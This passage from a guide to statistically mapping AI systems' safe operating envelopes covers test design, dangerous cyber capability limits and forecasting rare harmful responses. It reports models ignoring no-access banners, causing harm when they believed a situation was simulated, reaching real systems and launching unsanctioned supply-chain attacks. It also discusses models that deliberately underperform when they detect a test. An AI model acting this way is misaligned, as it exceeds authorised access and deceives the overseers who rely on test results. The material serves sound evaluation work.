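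Anthropic warns that its auditor adapts to the model and tries to draw out bad behaviour, so the rates of that behaviour are probably higher than in a fixed environment. As with other adaptive tests, two models may also face different conditions. To map the operating envelope, the tester should therefore rerun the auditor's successful approaches as fixed scenarios.

Anthropic could not check every automated judgement by hand, and has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in absolute rates, because a grader that is too strict will be too strict in both conditions. The comparison is reliable only if the grader makes the same errors in both. A grader shown a no-access banner may count a harmless page view as a violation, so it is safer to hide the altered lines from the grader.

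The hardest problem is that a model in a simulation may realise where it is. In every run with severe harm, the models had said they believed the situation was fake in some way. In 76% of its severe-harm runs, Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated, and in the other 24% it believed the infrastructure was real but the people were bots or actors. Anthropic points out that these beliefs were correct and appear to make harmful actions more likely. AISI found, by contrast, that models generally held back when they suspected their alignment was being tested. Recent Claude models suspected this much more often than Mythos 5, which wrote about it in only 2% of runs, so newer models may have improved less than they seem to have. AISI still recommends treating harmful actions in a simulation as important evidence, because models in the real incidents also wrongly claimed that the situation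 was fake.

### Crossing realism with authorisation

Most of Anthropic's comparisons change one condition and leave the rest of the transcript alone. They can show that a no-access banner works when Opus 4.7 thinks its target is real. But in a hacking exercise that looks simulated, the model might take the same banner for an obstacle that the organisers want competitors to get past. If so, authorisation cues would fail when a model believes it is in a simulation, which is when Mythos 5 did the most damage.

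A two-by-two factorial experiment would test this. The table gives the existing results for Opus 4.7, whose unaltered transcript already belongs in the "looks real" row.

| | No authorisation cue | Statement that access is not permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Target looks simulated | Not tested | Not tested |
| Target looks real | 69% | 23% |

If the missing rates were 80% and 34%, the statement would lower the rate by 46 points in both rows, and there would be no interaction. If they were 80% and 75%, the statement would work mainly on targets that look real. The tester should rerun all four cells with both cues in the latest tool output, because the reminder experiment showed that position matters. The statement should also avoid the word "production", so it doesn't act as a realism cue.

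The interaction is the difference between two differences. With n replays in each cell, its standard error is at most 1/√n. The 48 replays per cell that Anthropic seems to have used would give a standard error of up to 14 percentage points, which is small enough to detect an interaction of about 40 points four times out of five. Detecting a 20-point interaction equally often takes 200 replays per cell, or 800 per model. The same 800 replays would detect a main effect as small as 10 points just as reliably. Running the design on both Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 takes 1,600 replays.

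As with tasks, adding restart points is more useful than adding replays of the same point. The tester could use 20 restart points with ten replays each, keeping the same 20 points in every cell so that differences between points cancel out when cells are compared. The four Opus 4.7 runs all come from one exercise, so some of the points should come from transcripts of other exercises.

Adding the operator's prohibition as a third factor would waste half the replays for Opus 4.7, because the prohibition stopped the model completely and no other factor can show an effect where the rate is zero.

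### The combination that nobody tested

Anthropic acknowledges that before the incidents it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and also had no intended solution within its scope. It had many tests, but none included this combination, so Anthropic could not have learned about its effects from their scores.

A covering array would have reached this combination if both factors had been on the list. The coding firm's array would have missed it because its factor table includes whether a permitted solution exists but has no factor for realism. Adding one with three levels (simulated, mixed and real) would triple the full grid to 104,976 combinations, but 15 tests would still cover every pair, so the factor takes little extra testing once somebody has thought of it.

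One way to find such factors is to list what the test plan takes for granted and treat each assumption as a factor with two levels, true and false. In the four Claude incidents, the assumptions were that the internet connection was closed, that the research model's target would stay online, that the fictional company in Opus 4.7's exercise had no real namesake, and that the command for abandoning a task worked. An early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon an impossible task, but that command failed. Five tests would cover every combination of true and false for each pair of these four assumptions.

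Tests can miss a problem caused by a listed pair if the runs are too short. The runs in the four incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and the research model turned to unrelated systems only after more than 700 actions. A tester who stopped every run after 100 actions would have covered the pair but probably seen nothing wrong, so run length has to be a factor in the array too. Anthropic is now extending its evaluations to runs of thousands of turns.

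## Checking the map and judging a dangerous-capability limit

The tester should compare a fitted surface's predictions with new results before a firm relies on the surface, and should keep checking as the system changes.

### Confirmation runs

A *confirmation run* is one that the tester leaves out of the fit and uses to check the surface's prediction. For the contract assistant, some confirmation runs should use settings well inside the envelope, where the surface may have smoothed over a cluster of failures. Others should use settings near the boundary, because the firm will base its page limit on it.

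A single mismatch doesn't prove that the surface is wrong. DeLoach points out that check measurements contain random error too, and finds that a well-fitted surface is wrong at far fewer settings than the mismatches suggest. If the surface correctly predicts a 95% pass rate, the observed rate in a set of 100 confirmation runs will still be off by at least three percentage points about a quarter of the time.

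The tester should therefore decide in advance how many mismatches to accept. If a correct surface has a 5% chance of a mismatch at each of 20 settings, the tester should expect one mismatch and has less than a 2% chance of seeing four or more. If there are too many mismatches, the tester adds the results to the data, refits the surface and makes new confirmation runs, because the old runs are no longer independent of the surface. If the mismatches cluster inside the envelope, the firm should exclude that area until more runs show how far the problem extends.

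Confirming a setting that only just meets the limit takes many runs. With six instructions, the logistic surface predicts a pass rate of 96.3% at 16 pages and 97.6% at 5 pages. Distinguishing these rates from 95% with a 5% risk of each type of error takes about 2,500 runs at 16 pages but only 530 at 5 pages.

### A lack-of-fit test

*Lack of fit* is a systematic error that arises because the surface has the wrong shape. For pass/fail results, the tester can measure it with

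X² = sum of (k − np)² / (np(1 − p)) over all settings

where k is the number of passes in n runs and p is the predicted pass rate. If the surface is right and the runs are independent, X² averages about the number of settings minus the number of coefficients. The contract grid has 16 settings and six coefficients, so the average is 10, and a correct surface would exceed 18.3 only about 5% of the time. These figures are rough when a setting has very few expected failures. The logistic surface scores 1.4, which is unusually low because the grid's invented pass rates are smoother than real ones.

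X² can be under the cut-off even when the surface predicts one setting poorly. If the assistant had passed only 60 of 100 runs at 100 pages and six instructions, where the surface predicts 77%, X² would be 17, still under the cut-off. But the pass rate at that setting would be four standard errors below the prediction, so the tester should also look at the largest individual gaps between observed and predicted pass rates.

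A high total can also come from hidden differences between contracts. If the 100 runs at each setting were 20 questions about each of five contracts, with a correlation of 0.1 between runs on the same contract, the total would average 29 even for a perfect surface. Gaps scattered at random suggest this explanation, and the tester can correct for it by adding a random effect for each contract. If the surface misses in the same direction at neighbouring settings, it probably needs another term, or the tester should fit separate surfaces to two parts of the range.

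### A rival curve

Two surfaces can fit the same results but put the boundary in different places, so the tester should fit a second form and make new runs where the predictions differ most. In the earlier example of a model whose accuracy starts to fall at 350 instructions, the quadratic fitted to the percentages predicts 91% at 340 instructions, where the true rate is 99%. The quadratic fitted to the log-odds is 8 points too high at 380. With 100 checks at each setting, the tester would probably reject both curves and look for a bend between 340 and 380 instructions. If the firm has no budget for more runs, it should use the stricter of the two boundaries.

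### Repeating the check after a change

A model can change without getting a new name. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. An earlier version completed it in 3 of 10 in the institute's first tests, a difference that could easily be chance. But the newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated network no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

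The tester should therefore rerun a few settings on both sides of the boundary after every change to the model, prompt or tools. Suppose the old pass rate at one setting was 95%. In 100 new runs, ten or more failures would occur 3% of the time if nothing had changed, but 94% of the time if the rate had fallen to 85%. If ten or more runs fail, the tester should map the region again rather than pool the old and new runs.

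### Why zero successes cannot locate a limit

These checks work best when the tester has results on both sides of the boundary, but with a dangerous capability, every result may be on the same side. Suppose a tester wants to know whether an agent could carry out a cyberattack with a budget of a billion tokens. The tester can test only smaller budgets of 1, 10 and 100 million tokens, and sees no successes in 50 runs at each. Two invented logistic curves fit these results about equally well.

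| | Gentle curve | Steep curve |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate at 1 million tokens | 0.03% | Almost zero |
| Success rate at 10 million | 0.09% | 0.002% |
| Success rate at 100 million | 0.25% | 0.67% |
| Chance of 150 failures in 150 runs | 83% | 71% |
| Predicted success rate at 1 billion | 0.7% | 73% |

The data can't show how steep the curve is or where it rises. A success rate of zero everywhere fits best, so fitting software will return extreme coefficients or a warning. More runs at the same three budgets would lower the 5.8% upper bound on the success rate at each budget, but would provide little information about the rate at a billion tokens. The tester could take the slope from another model, but the prediction would then depend almost entirely on that slope.

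*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) examines a related problem using a theoretical model in which tests give an estimated lower bound on an AI system's capability. In one case, the tests detect only 10% of dangers beyond a certain level. Once the system passes that level, the gap between the estimate and its real capability keeps growing.

### Partial progress and the step that blocks it

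In Claude Mythos Preview's first tests on The Last Ones, milestone counts added detail to the completion rate. According to AISI, the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and passed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. If the steps were equally hard, that average would imply a 97.6% chance of passing each one and a 46% chance of finishing. The observed 30% is compatible with this, but ten attempts are too few for a strong test. AISI also plots the average number of steps passed against the tokens spent, up to 100 million per run, which shows whether an agent was still making progress when its budget ran out.

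But if an agent always passed the first 21 steps and never the 22nd, the same calculation would give it a 42% chance of finishing, when the real chance is zero. The tester can recognise this pattern because every run ends at the same step. For each step, the tester should report the share of runs reaching it that pass.

To learn about the later steps, the tester can start some runs just past the obstacle. If 50 runs reach step 22 and none pass it, the upper bound on the chance of passing it is 5.8%. If 60% of the runs that start after it finish, the chance of completing the whole attack is probably below 3.5%. But a new model that can pass step 22 may then finish 60% of its runs, with no gradual rise in the milestone count beforehand.

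### A jump between models

Results can change abruptly from one model to the next, as they did on the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a company network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12.

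Eleven successes in a row put the true success rate above 76% with 95% confidence, and 12 put it above 78%. These results don't show a clear difference between the two Astra models, but time and cost do. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's median success took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

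A curve fitted to Sol's results on this network would have had only zeros as data. Tests of single skills gave some warning, but its importance was easy to underestimate. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' security skills, reports that average success rose from 94% with Sol to 100% with GPT-6 Astra on network attack tasks, and from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. If an attack requires 20 such tasks in a row, a success rate of 85% per task gives a 4% chance of finishing, while a rate of 99% gives an 82% chance. A perfect score on single tasks also can't show whether the true rate is 99% or 99.99%, a difference that matters in a longer attack.

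Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. AISI's network was also hardened, but the two organisations used different targets and may have allowed different budgets or starting access. A "hardened" factor therefore needs defined levels before anyone can compare the results.

Extrapolating a trend across several models had failed earlier in the year. In November 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, and then Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends. Leaving out any one of the earlier models had moved the 4.7-month estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which showed that no single model determined the trend, but not that it would continue. AISI's chief executive, Henry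 de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected its new network to hold for much longer.

### The point that AISI measured

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes a configuration error that gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. The models had no login credentials, but AISI treats this as a starting point of assumed compromise, as if an attacker already had a foothold. AISI had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards and internet access. The network had automated security controls but no staff watching for attacks, no cloud systems and no real users.

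The 23 successes therefore belong on the map at the level "starts inside the network". They don't measure attacks from outside it or attacks against an active security team. The contrast between Sol and the Astra models is still informative if the error affected all three equally, though AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

The chance of a complete attack from outside is the chance of getting in multiplied by the chance of finishing from there. Based on AISI's results, the second probability is above 78% for GPT-6.2 Astra, provided a real break-in would leave the model in a similar position. If the model had, hypothetically, a 10% chance of getting in, at least 7.8% of its attempts at a complete attack would succeed. At $168 per attempt, each success would cost an attacker up to about $2,200 on average. The error therefore leaves a large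 gap in the map, but the result is still not reassuring. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

### Forecasting rare responses

Predicting how one model will behave over many more prompts is easier than predicting how the next model will behave. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start with the probability that a given prompt produces the harmful answer, which they call the prompt's *elicitation probability*. If the model gives the harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, the probability is 0.01%. They estimate it by sampling many answers or, with less computation, by calculating the probability the model assigns to one specific harmful answer.

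This measure shows differences between prompts that all look safe in a single run. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, describes how the highest probability should grow as the number of prompts increases. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

They plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare each one is, fit a straight line and extend it. On this line, −ln p shrinks to the same fraction of its previous value each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. In the invented example below, that fraction is 0.8.

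| Number of prompts | −ln p | Highest expected probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.5 | 0.001% | Test |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% | Test |
| 10,000 | 7.4 | 0.06% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 5.9 | 0.28% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. For requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. Some forecasts were much further off, and the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of 50. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

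In a more realistic check, Jones and colleagues repeatedly sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key word from the harmful instructions. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether any prompt would succeed more than half the time. They also forecast how often system prompts, the developer's standing instructions, would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Those forecasts were typically within about a factor of ten, but a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does as an agent.

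The method assumes the prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts. An attacker who adapts each prompt to the last answer breaks this assumption, and so does a new model. The forecast also depends heavily on which ten prompts score highest. Jones and colleagues tested it on older models and over at most a thousandfold increase in prompts, so a forecast for billions of requests goes well beyond their evidence. For an agent that works for hours, estimating even one elicitation probability would take many long runs.

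### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test can change the measured surface even if its abilities stay the same. Suppose an agent can complete an attack in 30% of runs but deliberately fails whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises 20% of runs as tests in a realistic network and 90% in an obviously artificial one, the tester will measure success rates of 24% and 3%. With a limit of 5%, the map would show a boundary between the two networks even though the agent is equally capable in both.

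More runs don't necessarily give better evidence that a model is safe. Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform on tests they detect, and considers a model that adopts a single strategy once it infers that it is being tested. All its answers then depend on that strategy, so together they can't reveal more about the model's safety than knowing the strategy would, and hundreds of harmless answers may be little better evidence than one.

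In tests of behaviour, recognition of the test can raise or lower the measured rate, as AISI's and Anthropic's contrasting findings on simulated attacks suggest. The tester therefore can't correct the results by adding a fixed amount.

If realism is a factor in the design, the tester can compare the same task in an artificial and a realistic setting. The tester can also compare runs where the model writes that it may be in a test with runs where it doesn't, although a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Signs of deliberate failure include passing hard steps but failing easy ones, and doing worse than an older model from the same family. If these signs appear, the tester can train a copy of the model on a few successful examples. If the copy's success rate jumps, the earlier failures are not evidence that the model lacks the capability.

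### Choosing a safety margin

A safety margin is the distance between the estimated boundary and the limit a firm enforces. For six instructions, the contract assistant's estimated boundary is 24 pages, with a standard error of about 5 pages. Subtracting 1.645 standard errors gives a limit of 16 pages. If contracts vary in hidden difficulty as much as in the earlier example, the boundary falls to 14 pages and the limit to 6. The firm could justify a higher limit by testing more contracts and showing that they vary less.

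For a dangerous capability, the margin also has to cover better elicitation by outsiders and any growth in capability before the next test. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. That range is too wide to use directly, so it is better to measure the effect on the relevant tasks. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, when a leading model's budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the tasks it could complete 80% of the time became about seven times as long.

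Suppose a company tests every six months and wants safeguards in place before a model can complete 20-hour attacks at that success rate. The table shows the task length at which the company should act. The last row assumes growth twice as fast as AISI's February estimate.

| Doubling time | Growth in six months | Alert level if tested with 50 million tokens | Alert level if tested with 2.5 million tokens |
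|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.7 times | 12 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 4.7 months | 2.4 times | 8 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 2.35 months | 5.9 times | 3.4 hours | 0.5 hours |

The trend has often been too slow, so the last row is a sensible starting point. The company can also test more often. Testing every three months would raise the alert level from 3.4 to 8 hours, assuming the fastest growth rate and the larger budget. Neither column includes a margin for random error or for attackers with more than 50 million tokens.

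### Approaching a hazardous limit in contained steps

Tests can do harm. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026. In most cases they used basic methods, such as reusing exposed credentials. Stronger models may also be more likely to break rules. AISI found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned software supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

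As in the build-up approach of flight testing, the tester can move towards the limit gradually:

1. Before any strong model runs, people try to break out of the test environment, search it for real credentials and check that the starting access matches the plan. A check of this kind could have caught the error in AISI's network.
2. The agent attempts separate parts of the attack on targets that hold nothing of value.
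3. The agent attempts the whole sequence in a closed network, while a monitor and a person can each end the run.
4. The tester raises the token budget, strengthens the defences or makes the setting more realistic, one change at a time.

Before each step, the tester writes down the expected number of successes and the reasons to stop. Those reasons should include any attempt to leave the environment, more successes than expected, and a monitor missing a violation the tester planted. Stopping rules also apply outside the test environment. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model before the company's own staff use it.

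### When to assume the capability is present

A company can act on a possible capability without first proving that it exists. While still testing Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

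More testing is worthwhile only if the result could change the decision. Let q be the probability that the model has the capability, H the expected harm if it does and the company adds no safeguards, and C the cost of the safeguards. If the safeguards would prevent the harm, the company should add them when qH is greater than C. Suppose H is 100 times C, so the company needs safeguards unless q is below 1%, and its current estimate of q is 20%. To change the decision, a test that finds no sign of the capability would have to reduce the odds by a factor of about 25.

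The skilled testing campaign in Kaur's example reduces the odds by a factor of nine, which would leave q at 2.7%. Two independent campaigns would reduce q to 0.3%. If the company can't run a second campaign safely, or if the model may be holding back in both for the same reason, the company should stop testing and assume the capability is present.

It should do the same when the remaining uncertainty is larger than the safety margin, or when the model passes even the hardest available tests. In AISI's set of shorter cybersecurity tasks, Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time, so those tasks couldn't show where it would begin to fail. AISI's tool *optstop* saves runs on an ordinary map by ending an evaluation once its estimates are precise or stable enough. For a dangerous-capability limit, a stable estimate isn't enough, because a success rate of zero also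 becomes stable quickly if the agent has a broken tool or too few tokens.

A company can assume that the capability is present and still release the model. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on high-risk cybersecurity help and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access. The tester then has to map a different boundary, the conditions under which those safeguards fail.
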